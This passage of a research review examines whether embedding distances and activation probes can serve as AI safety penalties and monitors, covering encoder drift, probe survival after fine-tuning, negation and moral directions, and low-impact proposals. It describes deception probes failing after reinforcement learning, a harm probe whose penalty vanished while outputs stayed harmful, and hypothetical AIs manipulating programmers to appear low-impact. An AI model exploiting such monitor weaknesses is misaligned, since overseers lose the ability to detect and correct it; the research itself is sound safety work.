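Refitting the probe after every update made the penalty much more effective. The probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees during training. Harmful answers became much less common, although the models seldom refused outright and often produced garbled text instead. The same method raised an honesty score for Qwen3-14B from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, and to 0.75 with several. However, the designer has to keep labelled examples, run them through the changed model and refit the probe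 throughout training.

### Freezing, re-encoding and forgetting

Freezing the encoder, as Turner and colleagues did in SafeLife, removes representation drift. But an agent usually reaches new places as it improves, and a frozen encoder can't learn from them. If the encoder was trained on images from an agent that moved at random, the distances may be least reliable in the situations that a skilled agent creates.

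In *Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration*, Tao, François-Lavet and Pineau (2020) keep training the encoder and store observations instead of embeddings. Their novelty bonus is the average L2 distance from the current embedding to its five nearest neighbours among all visited embeddings. After each round of training, they re-encode every stored observation and recalculate every stored bonus.

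Re-encoding doesn't fix the scale, so they add a loss for successive states s₁ and s₂:

max(‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)‖ − ω, 0), with ω = 0.5.

One loss keeps successive states no more than about 0.5 apart, while another pushes randomly chosen states away from each other. The limit applies to single steps because a limit on the size of the whole space would squeeze states together as the agent discovered more of them, and the bonus would fade. Before each new round of exploration, training continues until the predicted next embedding is, on average, within about 0.04 of the actual one.

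In a maze where the agent had to fetch a key before it could reach the goal, this method took 525 steps on average. The best alternative, which counted visits to groups of similar states, took 659, and random actions took 1,863. With only five trials, the lead over counting could be due to chance. When Tao and colleagues removed the loss on successive states, exploration in a simpler maze became more erratic. They did not test the method without re-encoding, so how much re-encoding contributes is unknown.

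If an agent re-encodes its whole history after every step, the computation grows quickly. Over 1,000 steps, the agent performs about 500,000 encodings instead of 1,000. Recalculating the bonuses also changes rewards the agent has already learned from. Tao and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.8 partly because so many rewards kept changing. At that factor, a reward ten steps away counts for only 11 per cent of its value.

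Never Give Up and E3B clear their memory at the start of every episode, so no stored embedding is older than the episode. The memory therefore keeps no record of what the agent explored in earlier episodes. If a side-effect penalty used a new baseline in each episode, it could hide lasting damage. For example, if a robot breaks a vase and nobody replaces it before the next episode, the broken vase becomes part of the new baseline.

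Another remedy is to divide each distance by a running average of recent distances, as Never Give Up does. This eventually cancels a doubling of scale. If each new distance has a weight of 1 per cent, the average takes about 69 steps to make up half of the change. But the average also rises when the robot causes more damage, which reduces the penalty for each broken vase. A designer could avoid this by computing the average on a fixed set of photographs, re-encoded regularly, so that it depends on the encoder and not on the robot's behaviour.

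Measuring distances with a slow-moving copy of the encoder makes them change more gradually. For example, each update might set the copy's weights to 99.9 per cent of their old values plus 0.1 per cent of the current encoder's. The copy then takes about 693 updates to follow half of a sudden change, so distances stay nearly consistent over short periods, but useful changes to the encoder reach the copy just as slowly. The copy eventually follows the encoder, so it delays drift but does not prevent it.

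A threshold has to change with the encoder as well. If all distances double, a safety filter that keeps its old distance limit allows only changes half as large. Conformal calibration requires the same rule to score the calibration examples and new actions, so its guarantee lapses when the encoder changes. The designer can restore the guarantee by rescoring the stored examples with the new encoder, provided they still resemble what the robot encounters. Recalibration cannot help if the new encoder places harmless changes further away than harmful ones.

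### Bonuses that change as the agent learns

A novelty bonus falls as places become familiar. Even with a perfect encoder, an agent that sees only its current surroundings can't predict the size of the bonus there. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, therefore give the agent the visit counts as an extra input. For E3B, they supply the matrix Σ that summarises the embeddings seen so far.

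This helped in several environments. In one difficult maze, whose layout and appearance changed every episode, E3B reached the goal consistently only with the extra input. On the largest version of DeepSea, a standard test of exploration, the method scored 0.42 with the DQN learning algorithm but below 0.10 with two other learning algorithms. The best version of an earlier approach, which trains separate policies for exploring and for the task, scored 0.10.

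An agent with memory might work out some of this history itself. That fits Malegaonkar and colleagues' finding that E3B helped a RetNet much more than a network without memory when reward came only at the goal. But Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that the extra input helped even agents with memory.

They name the changing weights of the bonus networks as another source of instability in inverse dynamics, random network distillation and E3B. Their method doesn't address it, because the agent can learn from the matrix how earlier embeddings were spread out, but not how the encoder has changed. Their results show that giving the agent information about its history helps, but don't show how much harm a changing encoder does.

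The problem is harder to avoid when the world model and the bonus learn together. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025), a system for exploring with a wheeled robot, uses the bonus

r_int = α·D_KL(q(z | h, o) ‖ p(z | h)),

where h summarises the past, o is the new observation, and α sets the strength. The distribution p is the world model's forecast of the latent z, and q is its estimate after receiving the observation. The KL divergence between them does not change if an invertible map rotates or stretches the latent space, which is an advantage over L2 distance. But the bonus may fall because the model has learned to predict a corridor, or because its encoder has stopped representing the corridor's details. The agent loses interest in both cases.

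Researchers could measure a changing encoder's effect directly by saving a few hundred pairs of observations and tracking the distance within each pair during training. Neither Tao and colleagues nor Creus Castanyer and colleagues report such a test, so the size of the effect in exploration is still largely inferred.

### Do probes survive fine-tuning?

Language models provide more evidence, although most of it concerns probes rather than distances. Companies use probes to monitor deployed models, and a probe fitted before an update may stop working afterwards. Duan (2026) fitted probes on two models, froze the probes and tested them after two kinds of update in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* Quantisation stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. LoRA is the standard fine-tuning method mentioned earlier, and QLoRA applies it to a quantised model.

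Duan measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Each case in the table is one probe at one layer of one updated model.

| Update | Cases | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all methods | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
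| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The 960 fine-tuning cases come from only eight fine-tuned models, so the evidence is narrower than the number of cases makes it look. But the contrast with quantisation is large and appears in both original models.

How often a probe degraded also depended on what it detected. Across all updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57 per cent of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36 per cent for those that detect harmful requests and 8 per cent for those that detect requests the model should refuse. Duan suggests that personal information may lie in low-variance directions that fine-tuning displaces easily, but does not test this. Some of the fine-tuning also trained the models to handle personal information differently, which may explain part of the result.

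A small fall in AUC can come with a larger practical loss. The median AUC for harmful requests fell by only 0.024, but the share of them caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

Probes for truth can still work after the extensive training that turns a basic language model into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took probes fitted on the basic version of Mistral 7B and probes fitted on the assistant version, and tested both on the assistant. On statements about cities, the basic model's probe classified 95.8 per cent correctly and the assistant's probe 95.9 per cent. On statements about translations from Spanish, the basic model's probe scored 88.8 per cent and the assistant's 84.1 per cent.

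Results from reinforcement learning are less consistent. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports that a frozen probe still worked on models trained until they gave the same verdict every time. It also cites research in which a probe stayed largely reliable even when its score influenced training, as long as no gradient passed through it. This supports the case for stop-gradients. But *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an average AUC of 0.376 for deception probes in four models after reinforcement learning, which is worse than guessing.

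Drift may not explain that failure. The same paper cites an AUC of 0.374 for models that were only prompted to deceive, and prompting doesn't change any weights. It argues that some truth probes learn to detect the answer the model is expected to give. In their training examples the expected answer is also the true one, so the labels can't separate the two. When the expected answer is false, the probe's scores reverse even though the encoder hasn't changed.

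### Translating new embeddings into old ones

When drift does make a probe fail, the information usually survives. Duan fitted new probes in 42 cases and typically recovered 98 per cent of the lost performance. Another repair needs no labels. The designer runs the same texts through the old and new models and fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, so that the original probe works on them. All 111 cases that needed repair met Duan's standard, which required recovering only half of the lost AUC or reaching 0.70. They often did much better, and the probes for personal information recovered almost all of their original AUC of about 0.855.

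A designer could use such a map to compare new embeddings with a stored baseline, if the old model is still available. Dingeto's results suggest that this may work better than re-encoding alone. The study's probes fell nearly to chance after 1,500 more training steps, and a map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations restored their performance. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, and the rest required stretching or mixing directions. Re-encoding both points would probably have left some distances altered, because it cancels rotations and shifts but not these other changes.

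Dingeto also tried training the model to keep chosen facts readable, using small extra networks that had to recover them from its activations. This worked, but the benefit faded once the extra training stopped. A new probe's accuracy at identifying one of 64 words fell from 99 to 32 per cent within 250 steps, and to 17 per cent after 2,000. Applying the extra training loss at every tenth step kept accuracy at 89 per cent.

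Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested re-encoded distances more directly. They describe each text by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed example texts, called anchors. Each model encodes the anchors itself, so rotating or uniformly scaling all its activations doesn't change the angles. A probe trained on these angles in one model can then work in a separately trained model, which is a harder test than training the same model for a few more steps.

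On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85 per cent of their advantage over guessing, but this varied by task. When the probe had to predict correct answers to general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, its AUC fell only from 0.962 to 0.959. On questions built around common misconceptions, it fell from 0.891 to 0.725. Unlike a penalty on the distance to one baseline, a probe learns from labels which of the several hundred angles matter, so the penalty may not transfer as well.

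### When the direction still detects but no longer controls

Some of the fine-tuning penalties described earlier measure movement along a refusal direction found in the original model. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) recomputed this direction at several points during fine-tuning and compared it with the original. The direction moved steadily in all three models tested, mostly in the early stages. As it turns further from the original, a penalty along the original direction detects less of any movement along the current one.

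The angle alone doesn't show whether the model still uses the direction when it refuses, so *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks the direction's angle and length separately and measures how far the refusal rate falls when the direction is removed from the activations.

The best direction for detecting a concept is often a poor one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment, and found that the best directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. When directions were carried from one model to another with a linear map, probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their advantage over guessing, but in 11 of 12 pairs of models the steering direction kept less of its effect. A probe that still works after fine-tuning is therefore only weak evidence that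 a penalty along an old direction still constrains what the model does.

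## Do these distances follow changes that matter morally?

Distances could be wrong for a safety penalty even if a designer freezes the encoder, spreads its variance evenly and confirms that the distances stay the same from month to month. None of these steps makes larger distances correspond to more serious harms.

### What a penalty needs from a distance

Let U(s) be the moral value of a state s, on whatever scale the designer thinks right. A small distance guarantees a small moral change only if there is a constant L such that

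|U(s) − U(s′)| ≤ L·d(φ(s), φ(s′)) for all states s and s′ that the agent can bring about.

A designer who treats a small distance as evidence of little harm is relying on a Lipschitz condition, which means that the difference in moral value between two states is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. The papers on side-effect penalties discussed above do not state this condition for moral value.

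L also has to be small. Suppose breaking a vase lowers U by 10 and moves the embedding by 0.5, while switching on a lamp leaves U unchanged and moves the embedding by 5. L must then be at least 20. To guarantee that U falls by no more than 1, the designer would have to cap the distance at 0.05, and switching on the lamp exceeds that cap by a factor of 100. A penalty has the same problem. With λ = 20, the penalty for breaking the vase matches the harm of 10, but the penalty for switching on the lamp is 100, so the robot would give up a great deal of useful work to avoid switching it on.

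The lamp doesn't violate the condition, which only limits how much harm a change can do when the distance is small. A designer could add a bound in the other direction, d ≤ M·|U(s) − U(s′)|, so that harmless changes get small penalties. But any two equally good states would then have to share an embedding, and an encoder that satisfied both bounds would represent only moral value.

If the encoder maps two states with different moral values to the same point, the distance between them is zero, so no L is large enough. For example, pictures of two operations may be identical although one patient consented and the other did not. The encoder can also cause the problem by dropping information, as the AnySafe projector did with the car's heading.

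Bisimulation metrics do satisfy a condition of this form, but for reward. Suppose that nothing in the environment is random, c_R = 1 and c_T equals the discount factor γ. The distance is then

d(s, s′) = |r₀ − r′₀| + γ|r₁ − r′₁| + γ²|r₂ − r′₂| + …,

where r_k and r′_k are the rewards k steps after s and s′. The two states' total discounted rewards cannot differ by more than this sum, so the condition holds with L = 1 if U is that total. An encoder that only approximates the metric satisfies it up to its own errors. But if the reward ignores the vase, so does the guarantee. Adding moral value to the reward would fix this, but a designer who could write U down could penalise losses of U directly and would not need the distance.

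### Can low impact be defined without values?

Designers use distance penalties because they cannot write U down. Researchers disagree about whether a measure of impact can do without it.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, argue that it might. They imagine a very powerful AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips or filtering spam. A list of things it must not do would have to grow with its power. They propose giving it the utility function u − μR instead, where u is the goal and R measures how much the world differs from one in which nobody had switched the AI on. In one version, the designer picks billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and sets

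R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

Here X means that the AI is on, and V_w is one possible combination of values for all the quantities. None of the quantities needs to matter morally. The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without affecting some of them.

Comparing probabilities helps an impact measure avoid penalizing an AI for chaotic effects it could not foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then decides a close election because the breakfast included apricots. If both candidates had an even chance beforehand and the AI could not foresee the effect, the probabilities hardly change and the breakfast counts as low impact.

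The formula needs work because R can stay small even when an AI fixes most of the quantities being measured. With 30 independent quantities that are each equally likely to be high or low, every combination has a probability of about one in a billion. An AI that fixed 20 of them would raise R to only about 0.001. Comparing the quantities one at a time would avoid this problem, and Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that softer versions of the formula might work.

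A deeper objection is that choosing what to measure still requires value judgments. Armstrong and Levinstein say they want to prevent important impact, since nobody minds if a president's atoms are slightly further to the left. Another of their proposals checks whether the AI's presence makes much difference to any of a large set of utility functions, which they want to cover roughly everything people care about. The proposals also target catastrophes. A surgeon's robot that ignores one patient's refusal would hardly affect a measurement such as the air pressure in Dhaka, so a measure that reliably prevented world takeover could still miss a serious wrong.

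*Low impact*, an Arbital page by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives another reason to hope for a value-free definition of impact. Which changes are bad depends on complicated human values, but "have fewer side effects" might have a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training. That core might also work better than a list of forbidden effects when the AI gains an ability that nobody anticipated.

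Yudkowsky then supposes that someone has found a sensible distance between any two outcomes, whatever the laws of physics, and has told an AI to cure cancer while keeping the world as close as possible to how it would be if the AI did nothing. The AI might kill other people to keep the death rate constant. It might alter its programmers' minds so that they behaved as if it had done nothing, or spread across galaxies to hold everything else in place. So some terrible outcomes can be closer to the world where the AI did nothing than the good outcome the designer wanted.

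Another of his examples is an AI that paints all cars pink. People will notice the new color, which is fine, but if the paint contains self-replicating machines, these may consume bystanders. Calling one consequence acceptable and the other bad requires values. A rule that exempts whatever follows from most ways of doing the task would not require them, and it would exempt people noticing their cars, since almost any pink paint will be noticed. But it would also exempt a release of radioactivity if most ways of shutting down a nuclear plant caused one, and an AI that shuts down the plant should prevent that release.

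Lindner and colleagues argue that a useful measure has to take values into account. In their example, an AI runs a chemical plant, and the penalty depends on the mass of waste. Suppose one reaction releases a kilogram of poison and another, equally productive, releases ten kilograms of oxygen. The AI would choose the poisonous reaction because it produces less waste. If the penalty's weight, λ, is high, the AI shuts the plant, and if λ is low, it still prefers the poisonous reaction. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free.

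They see more promise in penalties that compare the values of states, as AUP does, because the designer can choose value functions that separate poison from oxygen. But they concede that nobody knows how to specify those functions well enough, so the original problem remains. They also describe a 2019 method by Shah and colleagues that infers preferences from the state of the world, assuming that people have already arranged it to suit themselves. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been walking round it. This method could replace part of the designer's list. However, the current state of the world gives little evidence about harms that have never been possible before, and it mostly reflects the wishes of whoever had the power to arrange it.

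A compromise is to train the AI to predict which changes people would call problematic. A commenter on *Low impact*, a LessWrong version of Yudkowsky's page, argues that this loses nothing, because an agent that can learn what a big change is can use size as evidence of importance. If 1 per cent of big changes are important, its predictions will be at least as good as if it gave every big change a 1 per cent chance of being important.

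The reply there is about how many warnings people can check. Ten checkers who each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day can examine 440 items. If the AI ranks a catastrophe as the 1,000th most worrying item that day, nobody looks at it. The reply also expresses doubt that a concept learned from labelled examples would generalise safely to much cleverer plans.

The value-free approach seems strongest for takeovers and similar catastrophes, which would disturb almost any broad set of quantities. It is weak for poison and refused consent, where the harmful option can be the smaller change. A learned encoder doesn't settle the dispute, because its training determines what it measures and how much weight each quantity gets. If the encoder learned from human writing, though, some of those weights might reflect what people care about.

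### Embeddings of opposite statements

A probe may recover morally relevant information from an embedding even if that information has little effect on distances. Negation is a good test, since "the patient consented" and "the patient did not consent" differ by two short words but describe morally opposite situations.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested encoders designed to represent text for many purposes, such as search and classification. Eight of nine encoders placed the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" closer to its negation than to a paraphrase that people had rated almost equivalent, and the ninth placed the two equally close. In one encoder, the cosine similarity was 0.94 with the negation and 0.82 with the paraphrase. A cosine-distance penalty would therefore be 0.06 for reversing the meaning and 0.18 for rewording the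 sentence.

Cao then used a large collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. For pairs rated below 0.2, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to its partner in 99.27 per cent of cases. This is reasonable for a search engine, because the negation shares the topic. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, which are roughly equivalent in meaning, the negation was still closer in 51.57 per cent of cases. The partner was usually closer only for nearly identical pairs, in 77.25 per cent of cases.

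The encoders' output already contained information about negation. Cao measured how much each coordinate helped to make a paraphrase more similar to the original sentence than a negation was, and gave the most helpful coordinates more weight. This substantially improved the handling of negation without changing the encoders. Cao recommends the new weights only for tasks where negation matters, because other tasks depend more on topic. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead retrains the encoder on generated sets of sentences that contrast a statement with negated and hedged versions.

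Encoders that put pictures and text in one space have a worse problem with negation. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark with 79,000 examples. One task is to choose the correct caption for an image from four options. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82 per cent of the time when the correct caption listed what was present, but only 3 per cent when it listed what was absent. Larger versions of CLIP did no better overall. Two medical models also lost accuracy when they had to distinguish an X-ray that showed a lung condition from one that did not.

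Plots of the embeddings suggest why. CLIP's embeddings for captions with and without "not" overlapped. A version trained on negation separated them, but put "no dog" and "no cat" in almost the same place. An encoder trained only on text separated captions both by object and by negation. This is compatible with Cao's results, since two groups can be clearly separate and still be closer to each other than to sentences on other topics.

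*Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the similarity scores directly. For a phrase such as "no umbrella", it measured how often an image without an umbrella scored higher than an image with one. Random scores would give 50 per cent. The tests included two models that Alhamoud and colleagues had fine-tuned on tens of millions of captions with negations, so the two papers' results can be compared.

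| Model | Correct caption chosen from four (Alhamoud and colleagues) | Image without the object scores higher for "no X" (Alshehri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 39.2% | 11.2% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on negation | 54.4% | 12.7% |
| NegCLIP | 28.6% | 9.3% |
| NegCLIP, fine-tuned on negation | 56.2% | 10.9% |

Fine-tuning made the models much better at choosing captions but hardly changed the direction of the similarity scores. All four models still gave pictures of umbrellas higher scores for "no umbrella". A designer who used the benchmark score to choose an encoder for a penalty could easily be misled.

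To find out what the embeddings contained, Alshehri and colleagues split CLIP's embedding of "no umbrella" into a part along the embedding of "an umbrella" and a perpendicular remainder. The remainder alone ranked images correctly about 68 per cent of the time, but the part along "an umbrella" was so much larger that the full score was right only 12 per cent of the time. For "neither an umbrella nor a person", even the remainder was right only 17 per cent of the time, so giving it more weight would not help.

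A simpler repair works better. The designer uses the model only to score whether an umbrella is present, with a number p between 0 and 1, and takes 1 − p as the score for "no umbrella". This was right 88.7 per cent of the time. It works because subtraction handles the "no", so the distance doesn't have to. But the designer has to name the umbrella, so a safety penalty of this kind would need a list of concepts to protect.

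Models that answer questions can also mishandle negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that 20 models did much worse on negated questions about images, and that performance first fell and then rose as models got larger. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) reports that open models disagreed 80 per cent of the time with the statement that some people should not rob a store, while commercial models were far less affected. But a model can answer correctly using a direction that contributes little to the distance, so better answers would not prove that the distances had improved.

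### A moral direction

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for moral judgements in the embeddings of BERT, an early language model from Google. They put 54 verbs, from "murder" and "steal" to "compliment" and "smile", into questions such as "Should I steal?". They took the principal direction of the embeddings, m, as the moral direction. A phrase's moral score is the dot product of its embedding u with m, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

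They compared these scores with people's yes-or-no answers to 117 moral questions. The correlation was 0.78 for 29 students in Germany and 0.79 for 234 online participants from ten countries. BERT's scores also varied with context, with "killing time" scoring 0.4 and "killing people" −1.0. In 966 pairs of statements from another dataset, the morally better statement scored higher 84 per cent of the time.

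This is good evidence that moral information can be recovered from the embeddings, although finding the direction depended on the choice of verbs. The researchers picked many of the verbs because an earlier method had rated them as very good or very bad. With random sets of verbs, the principal direction correlated at most moderately with people's answers.

This finding is much weaker evidence about distance. The moral direction accounted for 25.64 per cent of the variance among the chosen verbs, so about three-quarters of the average squared distance between two verbs came from other directions. The moral share is probably smaller for ordinary sentences, which differ less in morality and more in topic.

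Even differences along the moral direction are not proportional to differences in people's judgements.

| Action | BERT's score | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Greeting | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

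Eating meat and eating humans are 0.1 apart on BERT's scale and 1.5 apart in the online participants' answers, so L would have to be about 15. Greeting someone and helping old people are 0.7 apart for BERT but only 0.1 apart for the participants. The moral difference per unit of distance therefore varies about a hundredfold between the two pairs. This factor is rough because the scores are rounded to one decimal place, but a single λ could not suit both pairs.

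The human scores are also a poor stand-in for U. They record the share of people who answered yes, so they measure agreement rather than the size of a harm. Stealing money and killing people both scored −1.0 among the students, because all of them rejected both. The two groups also disagreed about eating meat, so the choice of raters affects what counts as the right answer. Schramowski and colleagues warn that BERT mostly reflects English-speaking cultures, carries social biases and should not be used for moral advice.

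### Matching human judgements of similarity

A designer could try to make all the distances closer to human judgments of similarity, instead of looking for a moral direction. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested whether agents learn values more safely when they judge similarity as people do.

Their agents learn with a kernel, a table of the similarities between actions, and assume that similar actions deserve similar ratings. Suppose an agent has tried only one action, stealing sweets, and received a rating of −10. If the similarity between stealing sweets and stealing a bicycle is 0.9, a standard kernel method predicts a rating of 0.9 × (−10) = −9 for the bicycle, so the agent avoids stealing it without having to try it first. If the similarity is 0.1, the predicted rating is only −1. This method relies on much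 the same assumption as the bound on moral change.

In simulations, the researchers corrupted a table derived from the moral ratings to different degrees. Across more than 2,300 runs with three learning methods, agents whose tables were closer to the original earned more reward (rank correlations of 0.65 to 0.75) and took fewer immoral actions (−0.70 to −0.80). But this result was partly built into the design, because the original table came from the ratings that the agents had to learn.

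The experiment with human data is more informative, because people judged the similarity of 50 actions separately from their morality. The researchers compared similarity tables from 16 embedding models and four versions of GPT with the human table. Agents using these tables learned from 25 of the actions over 1,000 steps, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. Agents with more human-like tables earned more and took fewer immoral actions in both stages. Moving a model's table gradually towards the human one also improved its results.

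The same pattern appeared for most of ten kinds of rating, including honesty and fairness. The exception was the difficulty of an action, for which a more human-like table gave no significant benefit on new actions. When the reward was the length of the description, the human table was no longer the best choice, so it isn't better for learning everything.

These results suggest that human-like distances contain some moral information that a simple learner can use. They do not show that the distances could serve as a penalty without further labels, because every agent received moral ratings for the actions it tried. Similarity can also mislead such an agent. If its table gives returning stolen sweets a similarity of 0.9 to stealing them, because both involve stolen sweets, the agent predicts a rating of −9 for returning them.

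Muttenthaler and colleagues have used human similarity judgements to adjust image networks. This could make distances better match how people group objects, but people may well judge a cracked vase more similar to a whole vase than to a chair. To get distances suited to a side-effect penalty, a designer would probably have to ask people how much a change matters instead of how alike two pictures are. Their answers would be a source of human values, which Lindner and colleagues recommend using.

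### Do the distances hold up when an agent exploits them?

A correlation such as 0.79 describes a fixed set of examples, but an agent chooses which examples occur. Suppose it can choose among 10,000 plans, 100 of which are harmful but have very high rewards. If the distance is large for 99 of the harmful plans and close to zero for the last, a test on randomly chosen plans would almost never reveal the error. The agent would still choose that plan whenever it had the highest reward after the penalty. The bound on moral change therefore has to hold for every state the agent can reach, not just on average.

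Schramowski and colleagues came closest to testing a moral direction under this kind of pressure. As GPT-2 wrote, they gave a moral score to each possible next word together with the text so far, and removed the words that scored too low. A separate program judged whether the results were toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful. Without the filter, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 71 per cent of toxic prompts and 29 per cent of the others. With the strictest filter, the figures fell to 29 and 6 per cent.

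The moral score remained useful here, but this did not test whether a model could learn to exploit the score's errors. The filter only chose among words that GPT-2 already rated as likely, and nobody trained GPT-2 to raise its moral score. Wynn and colleagues' agents did seek reward, but they could choose only from a fixed list of actions and could not invent one for which the similarity tables were wrong.

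Training against a score is a harder test, and the frozen probe for harmful text described earlier failed it. The penalty vanished even though the models' answers stayed harmful and their activations still held the information about harm.
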